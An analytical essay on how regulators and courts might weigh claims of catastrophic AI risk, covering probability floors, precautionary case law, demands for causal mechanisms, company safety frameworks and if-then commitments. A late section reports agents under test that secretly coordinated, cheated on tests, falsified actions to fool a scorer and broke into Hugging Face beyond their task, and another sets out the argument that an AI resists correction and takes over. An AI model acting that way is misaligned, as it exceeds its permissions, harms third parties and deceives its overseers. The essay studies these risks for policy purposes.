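A probability floor above zero limits how many mutually exclusive scenarios can count. If each scenario must have a probability of at least t, at most 1/t of them can count, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With a floor of 1 in 4,000, the limit is 4,000 scenarios. If their total probability is 10%, the limit falls to 400.

The unrestricted veto lets critics add scenarios without limit. With a probability floor, a critic can add a scenario to a full list only by taking probability away from others. Lohn's Plausibility sets no such limit, because any number of incompatible scenarios can each have a Plausibility of 1 when nobody knows anything about them.

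The limit holds only if one set of probabilities covers all the scenarios. If a hundred critics each assign their own probabilities, the total can be far more than 1, so a regulator or a court has to choose a single set.

Whether a risk falls below the floor also depends on what counts as one scenario. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI system helps terrorists release a deadly virus. A company could divide this into 10,000 scenarios according to the town where the outbreak starts, each with a chance of about one in a million, and argue that all of them fall below the floor. The sensible answer is to add the probabilities of the scenarios that the same precaution would prevent, since the break-even formula compares the cost of a precaution with everything it protects against.

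### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He hopes the slogan in his title will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms.

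Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors put up with many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can kill the patient. Price thinks that, similarly, people who want to set aside a risk of extinction should need a much stronger case than people who want to take it seriously.

To find an acceptable level of risk, Price looks first at the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the true figure was about 1 in 100. AI ought to be much safer than a shuttle, so Price turns to commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a "very crude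 upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

The figure of 1 in 10 million is hard to apply because Price doesn't say what corresponds to a flight. If it is the release of an AI system, a million releases would carry a total risk of almost 10%. By the break-even formula, a precaution that halves a 1-in-10-million risk to eight billion people is worth at most 400 lives. That could easily justify an investigation, but not a pause that held up an important medicine. The figure is therefore a reasonable bar for looking into a danger, which is what Price says *Nature* failed to do. Justifying a halt to development would take a higher probability, or an argument that counts future generations.

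Price considers whether such a low bar would prohibit almost anything, as in Pascal's mugging, and calls this "a reasonable point". He replies that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, and adds that the claimed probabilities for AI aren't tiny anyway. Relying on expertise would rule out the mugger's claim. But Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides of the AI debate, so a legislature would still have to ask what the worried experts know that supports their worry.

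### Cut-offs that regulators use

American rules on nuclear waste set a minimum probability for the events that a safety assessment may consider. They required the Department of Energy to assess what might go wrong over thousands of years at Yucca Mountain, a proposed waste repository in Nevada. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), the assessments must leave out "very unlikely" events, meaning those with less than one chance in 100 million per year. The copy of the rule that FindLaw lists as current in January 2025 has the same number. A document from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives the equivalent threshold as a 1 in 10,000 chance over the 10,000 years that the assessment covers.

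For the standards on groundwater and human intrusion into the repository, the department must also leave out events with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. An event just below that line has almost a 10% chance of happening within 10,000 years, so the rules exclude some events that a cautious person might want to know about. The department may skip a more likely event if including it wouldn't significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years.

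These limits depend on the event's probability, not on how many people it would kill. Ignoring the number of deaths is easier to defend for a repository, where even a very bad leak would harm a limited number of people, than for a technology that might kill everyone. If an AI system had a one-in-100-million chance per year of causing human extinction, the expected loss would still be 80 lives a year.

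Aircraft regulators set lower probability limits for more harmful failures, much as Price recommends. According to Sassofia (2024), a training company that summarises the European rules for large aircraft, the rules allow a catastrophic failure an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour, and they allow higher probabilities for less severe failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from an overall aim of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could cause a fatal accident, each one can have only a hundredth of that risk.

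The aircraft limit also has a different purpose from the one at Yucca Mountain, which assessors use to decide which events to leave out. An aircraft manufacturer can't leave out an engine fire just because it is unlikely, but has to analyse it and show that its probability is low enough. In legal terms, the Yucca Mountain limit resembles a burden of production, which determines what needs an answer, while the aircraft limit is part of the standard of proof that the answer has to meet.

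Aircraft engineers don't rely on probabilities alone. Sassofia notes that designers should assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. Emergency evacuations can have too many different causes for anyone to determine their probability. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, therefore considers it acceptable to require particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for some evacuation equipment, rather than a probability analysis. An AI regulator who had no idea whether a risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million could do the same.

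European courts use a test that sets no numerical threshold for probability. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics from animal feed, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the drugs and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern first arose, and thought the Danish data didn't justify a ban. Pfizer asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the Council's ban.

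In *Pfizer* (case T-13/99), decided in September 2002, the court held that a preventive measure can't rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the court also did not require conclusive proof that the risk was real. The Council had several scientific studies that suggested a link to resistance, and the court thought that was enough, especially since resistance is virtually irreversible. The Council could disagree with its scientific committee as long as it gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. According to the UN Environment Programme's record of the case, Pfizer lost on every claim.

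In Lohn's terms, the court required some Belief, not just Plausibility. It let public authorities decide what level of risk is acceptable. That gives them a lot of freedom, but a scenario doesn't count if its only support is that nobody has refuted it.

Later pesticide cases come even closer to rejecting the unrestricted veto. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024), authorities can't require proof of zero risk before relaxing a precaution, because zero risk doesn't exist in practice. But *Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that EU judges have followed a "quantitative threshold approach" when somebody challenges a regulatory act as too lax. It calls this approach legally sound but unable to do justice to the precautionary principle.

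### Whose losses set the standard?

Setting a sliding cut-off requires valuing the loss, and people value losses differently. Carter and Peterson present this as a puzzle for defenders of the precautionary principle. In a later reply to a critic, they illustrate it with an experimental nuclear reactor that might melt down. Weaker evidence should be enough to justify precautions if the meltdown would kill ten billion people than if it would kill ten. The standard of evidence should therefore depend on the severity of the damage, which someone has to judge.

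An environmental regulator may think the extinction of a species of Alaskan salmon is a severe loss, while a construction company that wants to build there doesn't. If one person's judgement is enough, almost any damage will count as severe. If the rule averages everyone's judgements, Carter and Peterson expect companies always to understate the damage and environmental agencies always to overstate it. The average would then hardly change with the actual damage.

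In *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, Steglich-Petersen replies that any rule for weighing costs needs someone to decide whose interests matter, and that people usually decide this through ordinary politics. Carter and Peterson answer that politics can help people apply a rule, but that their puzzle is about what the rule should be.

For human extinction, Steglich-Petersen's argument is stronger. The company's managers would die along with everyone else, and even very stubborn managers would admit that ten billion deaths are worse than ten. People can still dispute how much future people count and how much would be lost through a delay. A legislature can settle both questions before anyone presents a scenario, for example by writing into the law that only people now alive count. The person presenting the scenario then couldn't set the stakes, as Pascal mistakenly let the mugger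 do.

### When the estimate may be wrong

Carter and Peterson's other puzzle is about estimates that nobody trusts. Suppose toxicologists put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but think there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct. It would be ridiculous to ignore the substance, because the real risk could be much higher. Yet if the toxicologists multiply the two numbers, they get 0.01 × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻¹¹, so the substance seems safer the less they trust their estimate.

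They could instead calculate the probability that the substance is safe, which is 0.01 × (1 − 10⁻⁹), or just under 1%. Distrust then makes the substance seem more dangerous. Carter and Peterson agree that this is the better result, but they see no principled reason to calculate it this way. They also reject separate cut-offs for the estimate and for confidence in it. A risk could then fail because confidence was slightly too low, even if its estimated danger was a thousand times smaller than that of a risk that passed.

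Steglich-Petersen thinks the burden of proof is a reason to calculate the probability of safety, if the developer has to show that an activity is safe. Carter and Peterson reply that the burden only determines who has to provide information, and that a developer could provide it as a probability of safety or of harm. They add that many people's support for shifting the burden isn't itself a reason to shift it.

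Both calculations leave out the risk that remains if the estimate is wrong. Call the estimate p₁, the chance that it is right q, and the risk if it is wrong p₂. The overall probability of harm is then

P = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂

When the toxicologists multiply two numbers, they assume that p₂, the probability that the substance causes cancer if their estimate is wrong, is 0. When they calculate the probability of safety instead, they assume that p₂ is 1. Neither assumption is sensible. If they think p₂ is about one in a million, the overall risk is also about one in a million.

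Carter and Peterson compare two answers that are, in effect, Lohn's Belief and Plausibility. Multiplying gives a Belief in harm of 10⁻¹¹, and subtracting the probability of safety from 1 gives a Plausibility of about 0.99. Steglich-Petersen's method therefore has the same fault as the unrestricted veto. If nobody has studied a system, q and the system's calculated probability of safety are both 0, even if the system only forecasts the weather.

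Steglich-Petersen offers a way around this in a footnote, suggesting that "good grounds" for suspecting harm could be an initial test before the burden shifts. A critic would first have to provide some Belief in the danger, as the farmer does, and only then would the developer have to reduce its Plausibility.

The chance that a risk analysis is wrong matters most when the cut-off is very low. Suppose a developer's analysis puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious error, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is ten times Price's limit, and almost all of it comes from the possible error. Design changes that only lower the one-in-a-billion figure would barely reduce the overall risk.

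Aircraft manufacturers can check their analyses against millions of flights. AI developers have no comparable record, so a legislature that made a limit of 1 in 10 million a condition of approval might create something close to an unrestricted veto. The developer in this example would fall well within a limit of 1 in 4,000.

Critics have the same difficulty showing that a risk is above the cut-off. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that a forecaster's track record can hardly distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from a risk of 1 in 100. A cut-off of 1 in 4,000 lies between the two. If the evidence can't establish which side of the cut-off a risk is on, whoever bears the burden of proof still loses.

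### Many risks that each fall below the line

A developer can also stay below a cut-off by taking one small step at a time. In *Time for caution*, Thoma (2022) raises this problem for precautionary principles in general, and Vredenburgh applies it to AI. Each decision to build or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the risk of extinction, so no single decision calls for precaution, even though all the decisions together may add a great deal. If 10,000 releases each carry an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, each release is far below a cut-off of 1 in 4,000, but the total risk is almost 10%.

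Vredenburgh doubts that regulators could notice when the total risk gets close to the limit and stop there, because the limit is probably vague and one more system never seems to make the difference. By contrast, Stefánsson's example of two systems that are each safe enough alone but too risky together has a sharp limit of 1%.

The precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge each decision separately or all of them together, and Vredenburgh points out that the two approaches lead to opposite conclusions. The principle will probably favour deploying a new medical system judged on its own, because the benefits are large and the risk is minute, but the development of advanced AI as a whole may be risky enough to call for caution. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose whichever time horizon suits their culture and circumstances, and is pessimistic because they have been so short-sighted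 about climate change.

The aircraft rules suggest setting a limit on the total risk and dividing it among the releases. If a legislature would accept a total risk of 1 in 4,000 from a thousand releases, each release can have a risk of up to 1 in 4 million. The total then can't exceed the limit, even if the risks are related, as long as each estimate accounts for the systems already in use.

But the Federation could assume 100 dangerous failures because engineers know what is in an aircraft. Nobody knows how many AI systems companies will release, so a regulator would have to set a budget for each year or each developer. Dividing the budget also makes each individual limit too low to measure. And both sides can abuse the choice of what to add up, since a company will want to consider each update separately while a critic may want to count every computer program ever written.

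Assessing the systems one at a time may also miss risks that come from the connections between them. Vredenburgh compares this with a financial crisis. For decades banks reduced their cash reserves. While reserves were still adequate, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was bad enough to make regulators act until the whole system had become fragile. Central banks now use stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh thinks researchers need to develop similar tests for societies that depend on many connected AI systems.

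## Must a risk claim say how the catastrophe would happen?

Someone who can't estimate how likely a catastrophe is may still be able to explain how it would happen. Many people therefore want a risk claim to come with a mechanism, a causal path whose steps others can check. A developer who hears only that a new system might end civilisation won't know what to test. But if a critic says the system will copy itself to outside computers and then shut down power grids, the developer can test whether it can copy itself, and engineers can examine the grids.

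In the philosophical debate over AI survival stories, Svarc's *Defending Alignment* is one paper that asks for such a mechanism. Svarc grants that powerful AI systems may come into conflict with people, but wants a "concrete mechanism" that leads from conflict to destruction. Countries also come into conflict, but someone who predicted that they would destroy humanity would have to mention weapons that could do it, such as nuclear ones, and the psychology of the people likely to control them.

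A mechanism is worth little if no evidence supports its steps. The stranger in Balfour's pub gives a complete causal path from the price of a pint to the survival of humanity, but he has no evidence for any of it. To exclude his claim, a legislature would have to require steps that people can check and some reason to believe them.

Good evidence can also justify a claim when nobody can explain the mechanism. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate among mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many colleagues rejected the finding, partly because it didn't fit their theories of disease, but they should have accepted it because of the drop in deaths. Nobody has comparable data on extinction by AI, so anyone who predicts it has to rely much more on an explanation of how it would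 happen.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Otto Rössler's fear of a black hole at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) did have a mechanism, and physicists could therefore say a great deal about it. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, worked through the scenario for the case where black holes are stable. For the Earth to be in danger, all of the following would have to be true:

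1. Space has extra dimensions that make gravity unusually strong at very short distances, so that the collider can produce microscopic black holes.
2. The black holes don't evaporate, although physicists expect them to vanish within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
3. They lose their electric charge, although the quantum effect that would remove it is closely related to the one that would make them evaporate.
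4. The Earth's gravity captures them.
5. They swallow matter fast enough to destroy the Earth before the Sun's natural life ends.

Most physicists thought the first condition somewhat unlikely and the second close to impossible. The third made the combination even less plausible, because it is hard to think of a consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but don't evaporate. Even so, Giddings and Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that the standard view of evaporation was wrong, and looked for other evidence.

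The usual argument that the LHC was safe relied on cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Earth all the time. Some of these collisions release more than 100 TeV of energy (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts), while the LHC was designed to reach 14 TeV. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, they should have destroyed the Earth long ago.

The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions is weak evidence about whether neutral black holes made at the LHC would be dangerous. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever it produces keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. A black hole moving that fast would still stop inside the Earth if it had an electric charge, but a neutral one might fly straight through. The LHC collides two beams head-on, so some of its products could be slow enough to stay.

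Giddings and Mangano closed the gap with evidence from white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with roughly the mass of the Sun and about the size of the Earth. Cosmic rays hit white dwarfs too, and these stars are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. If black holes produced this way grew quickly, they would have destroyed the stars, yet astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

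How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. A black hole inside the Earth could do harm within the Sun's lifetime only if that distance is above about 20 nanometres. But at any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that still exist. The survival of those white dwarfs therefore rules out every distance at which the Earth would be in danger.

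Where something was uncertain, the calculations used the worst case, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star. These assumptions probably understate how reassuring the stars' survival is.

Giddings and Mangano acknowledged several remaining doubts. They had a further argument from neutron stars, which are even denser than white dwarfs, but it would fail if the most energetic cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei and cosmic neutrinos were scarcer or less reactive than expected. Nobody had yet measured those neutrinos. Giddings and Mangano also couldn't rule out that outflowing energy would slow a black hole's growth inside a white dwarf.

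Outside critics raised other doubts. The physicist Rainer Plaga argued in 2008 that radiation from a slowly evaporating black hole might do damage, and Giddings and Mangano replied that this scenario was inconsistent. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued more generally that a safety analysis may itself be mistaken, and they applied this concern to the collider.

Having several links also helps with that problem. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they still have the evidence from white dwarfs. The Earth could be in danger only if a single mistake affected both arguments or each argument had its own mistake.

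White dwarfs have survived cosmic-ray collisions for a billion years or more, which is evidence that similar collisions in a particle collider are safe. We have no comparable natural record for superintelligent machines.

### Mirror bacteria

A stated mechanism can work against developers as well as help them, as it did with the collider by giving them something to refute. It worked against them in December 2024, when 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made and which the scientists thought were at least a decade away.

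Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one. Natural proteins, for example, are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had worked towards making one.

They explained step by step why a mirror bacterium could be a disaster. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not notice one. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could live on nutrients that have no left or right form. It might therefore spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants, with little to hold it back.

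The group published a technical report of about 300 pages and asked other researchers to look for flaws. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger wasn't real. This shifts the burden of proof, but the group first made a case detailed enough for an immunologist or an ecologist to attack one part of it.

Researchers can also test some of the links safely. They can expose immune cells to mirror-image proteins, which can't reproduce, and see whether the cells respond. A strong response would weaken the case for the ban. Cohen's long-term planning agents would be harder to test this safely.

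### The criteria that AI companies use

Some AI companies have written a similar requirement into their safety policies. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its plan for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models, covers a risk only if it is "plausible". Meta defines a plausible risk as one where people can identify a causal pathway to the catastrophe and define at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate. This definition requires a mechanism but not a minimum probability.

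The risk must meet three other criteria. The outcome has to be catastrophic. It has to be "net new", meaning that people couldn't bring it about at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. And the damage has to be immediate or impossible to repair.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives almost the same list and adds that the risk must be measurable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this approach to three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several of the largest developers, has a looser version. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) mentions a "credible pathway to extreme harm" among the features that justify special treatment for a risk.

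These criteria function roughly like a burden of production, because they determine which dangers a company has to answer. But unlike the chemical plant in the farmer's case, a company that writes its own criteria decides what counts as evidence against it, and it can change those criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. However, OpenAI published a document in May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European legal requirements, and that document does cover harmful manipulation, along with loss of control.

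The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". It excludes any danger that nobody knows how to measure, however strong the argument that the danger is real. This also gives a company a reason not to develop new tests, since a danger without a test stays off the list.

Requiring a risk to be measurable is stricter than requiring a mechanism. In the collider scenario, nobody could measure a stable black hole because nobody had ever seen one, but physicists could work out what such black holes would do to white dwarfs and then look at the white dwarfs. A rule requiring checkable consequences would therefore have let physicists consider the scenario and refute it, but one requiring a ready-made test might have excluded it from the start.

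Meta's framework is a little more open than its criteria suggest. In it, Meta concedes that there may be "unknown unknowns" and names some outcomes that deserve investigation now even though researchers can't yet measure them rigorously. When the mechanism behind a worry is still vague, it seems sensible to do some research and hold off on anything stronger.

### Why a detailed story can mislead

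A critic who has to give a mechanism may be tempted to give a very detailed one, and detail makes a story less probable. The chance that an AI system kills everyone with a virus can't be higher than the chance that it kills everyone somehow. Adding that the system bribes a laboratory in a particular city lowers the probability further.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event it includes. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the two events together could not be more likely than the suspension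 alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

So a legislature that asks for complete stories may reward good storytellers. It could protect itself by asking for the probability of each link, as with the company's tale of a pandemic during an AI halt. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the standard argument about losing control of AI in five steps:

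1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI to do. (King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat.)
2. Whatever its final goal, the AI will probably pursue certain useful means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.
3. It may improve its own intelligence, which helps it to improve further, until it far exceeds people.
4. When people notice that it isn't doing what they meant and try to correct it, it resists.
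5. Because it is so much more capable, it wins.

If each step had an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the whole chain would have a 33% chance. At 50% each, that falls to 3%. But multiplying may understate the risk, because some steps could be replaced by others. An AI might become far more capable than people through years of ordinary engineering, so refuting the third step as written would not refute the conclusion.

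The same is true of whole stories. Suppose there were 20 separate routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.5%, for a total of 10%. A developer who asked for a specific story would get one of them and could perhaps show that it was impossible. The developer would then have won the argument, but the total would fall only to 9.5%, leaving the public hardly any safer.

The critic could then present the second story, and after that the third. Demanding complete stories can therefore be unfair to whichever side tires of the exchange first.

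### Predicting a defeat without predicting the moves

MIRI's researchers have a more basic objection to the demand for a story, which is that you can be confident of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing how. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2008 about the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone can predict that Kasparov will beat an amateur, even though predicting each of his moves would require playing as well as he does. On this view, asking how a superintelligence would defeat humanity is like asking the amateur which move will lead to checkmate.

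The argument is correct about chess, and we can be confident about a result without knowing the details of how it will happen. But we are confident in Kasparov because we know he is trying to win, we have a long record of his games, and the two sides start with the same pieces. If he started with only a king and two pawns, a decent amateur would probably beat him.

Each of these facts has a counterpart in the argument about AI that needs its own support. The AI has to have goals that conflict with ours. It has to be better than us at what matters in a real conflict, such as gaining resources and influencing people, and not only at games or exams. And it has to start from a position where being cleverer is enough to win, which may depend on what its developers have connected it to.

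MIRI does argue for most of this separately. Its researchers hold that AI won't stop at human ability, and that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. They support the first claim with the example of the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One system, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days, without seeing any human games.

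The comparison with chess therefore supports only the last of the five links that Swoboda and colleagues describe. It is a good reason not to ask how an AI would defeat humans, but anyone making a risk claim still needs to explain why the two would come into conflict.

Svarc thinks the argument is weakest in this earlier part. We can't infer how much power an AI would seek, or what it would give up to get it, from the fact that power is useful for almost any goal. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. Svarc writes that to predict destruction, a critic has to defend the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best option is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

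The chess argument is also easy to abuse. A critic can answer any safeguard a developer proposes by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it. This answer is fair only if the critic has already given evidence of the conflict and of the difference in ability. Otherwise it is the unrestricted veto again, since no safeguard could ever be good enough.

### Catastrophes with no single cause

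Some possible catastrophes have no single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts decisive risks, in which an abrupt event such as an AI takeover ruins humanity, with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms from AI build up and interact for years. These harms weaken institutions until an ordinary shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

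Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, though no machine has decided to harm anyone.

Anyone who insists on a single causal path will reject this scenario, and so will a company that considers only immediate or irreparable harm. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually, but it leaves them to its other safety processes, so they don't trigger its framework's commitments to hold back a model.

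Yet accumulative risk does have a general mechanism, which Kasirzadeh describes in four stages: a small disturbance occurs, it spreads through connected systems, feedback makes it larger, and at some threshold the whole network changes abruptly. Other networks have gone through such stages. A trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a financial market, and the failure of one power station can overload the next.

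People can look for the early stages of an accumulative catastrophe in existing AI. A regulator could put an error into one system's output and see whether the systems that rely on it correct the error or pass it on. If they reliably corrected it, the case for such a catastrophe would be weaker.

The last stage is much harder to check. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage would bring society to the threshold, and leaves that for other work. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk with climate change, but climate scientists can measure greenhouse gases and have a theory of how much warming a given amount will cause. Nobody has a similar measure for the erosion of institutions. And if Vredenburgh is right that such systems absorb shocks well until they are close to the threshold, we would learn little from a long run of minor accidents without a disaster.

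The evidence so far would justify monitoring and experiments. Stopping a particular AI model would be difficult to justify on these grounds, because the danger comes from thousands of systems together and the critic can't say what that model adds.

### Asking for a type of mechanism

The farmer with the poisoned well doesn't have to say which drum leaked or when. A judge would still want some evidence that solvent can get from the plant to the well, and would doubt the claim if the groundwater flowed from the well toward the plant. Under a similar middle position on AI, critics would have to name a type of mechanism whose parts people can test, but wouldn't have to describe exactly how the catastrophe would unfold.

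Meta does something like this for loss of control. Its framework considers how people would lose control of an AI, rather than trying to list the disasters an uncontrolled AI might cause, many of which may be impossible to foresee. Many of the ways people could lose control involve the failure of the same few safeguards, and Meta concentrates on two of them, the ability to understand a system before releasing it and the ability to monitor it afterwards.

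If every route to a catastrophe requires monitoring to fail, the total risk can't be higher than the chance that monitoring fails, however many routes there are. A developer who showed that this chance was below 0.1% would have shown that the total risk was too, even counting routes nobody has thought of. A critic could make a serious case by showing that monitoring often fails, without guessing what the AI would do next.

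The advantage disappears if some routes avoid the shared link. An accumulative catastrophe could happen even if every system were perfectly supervised. A careful developer would therefore have to argue both that the routes share a link and that the link is strong.

Meta also assumes, in a footnote, that catastrophic harm would "eventually materialize" once a system that people can't control stopped performing as intended. Svarc would want an argument for that. The assumption is striking because Meta elsewhere insists on a causal pathway, though it may be reasonable for deciding what to test. A legislature considering a worldwide ban would need more justification than that.

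### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is some of the best evidence so far about which steps in the argument hold. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. METR independently evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research also took part in the investigation.

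OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the test was scored.

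| Link | Evidence from the incident |
|---|---|
| AI pursues something its developers didn't want | Observed. Agents put enormous effort into cheating. |
| It seeks access and resources as a means | Observed. Agents broke into another company's systems. |
| It knowingly crosses limits | Observed. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. |
| It conceals its actions | Partly observed. About 7% of the records contained falsified actions, apparently small trials meant to fool an automated scorer. |
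| It resists people who try to stop it | Not established. |
| It would do severe harm to people | Not investigated. |
| People can't regain control | Not observed. The attack ended, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model. |

Oversight was poor during the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying it out. The company had also had a warning in early July, when heavy agent activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, fixed a weakness and erased the messages that agents had been leaving for each other. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

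A critic can fairly say that several links in the chain are no longer speculative. In the incident, hundreds of agents coordinated against their instructions, which a developer might previously have said would never happen.

The incident is weaker evidence for the later links. The agents sought access because it seemed useful for getting a good score, which supports the modest claim that AI systems pursue useful means to their goals. It doesn't show that they would seek power at any cost to people. Some of their behaviour even fits the standard argument badly. An AI that valued its own survival as a means to its goal should avoid being switched off, but some agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own task, and several crashed as a result. (Many of these had little chance of a good score left, so they weren't giving up much.)

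The setting was also unusual because OpenAI had deliberately switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain why they helped each other so readily. METR also had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents. These ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled it.

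METR's investigation covered only part of July, and OpenAI reports that agents got further into its systems after that period. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. Someone who predicts extinction most needs evidence on that last question. Researchers can look for it in current agents, but if Cohen is right, a more capable agent might recognise the experiment and behave well until it was over.

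## Can risk claims be tied to measured AI capabilities?

The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can do some of the things critics had warned about, but it did not settle how anyone should respond. A developer can decide part of the response in advance by promising that if a system can do X, the developer will put safeguard Y in place before doing Z. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will block that help before releasing the model. X is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that calls for further safeguards.

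To use such a promise, a critic has to name the ability that the catastrophe requires. Testers can then check whether any system has it. If none does, the developer only has to test again when the next model is ready. A critic who fears that a weather model will end civilisation can't use the promise, because nothing the model can do would bring that about. Adding more scenarios doesn't help the critic much either. If forty-one scenarios all require a model that can copy itself to outside computers, one test covers all of them for now.

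People who disagree about the danger can still agree to add a safeguard if a model reaches a set capability threshold. Suppose the safeguard would cost $100 million. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance that any model will reach the threshold expects the promise to cost only $1 million, plus the price of the tests. A worried person who sees a 90% chance expects it to cost $90 million but thinks the money would be well spent.

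### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, set out this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his version, the developer also agrees to delay release, or even development, if the safeguards aren't ready in time.

Companies had started making such promises by September 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, the policy set capability levels with matching safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own thresholds. GovAI says such frameworks later served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

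Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework it rewrote in April 2025. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. All three companies have a threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

| Company | If a model can | Then the company | When |
|---|---|---|---|
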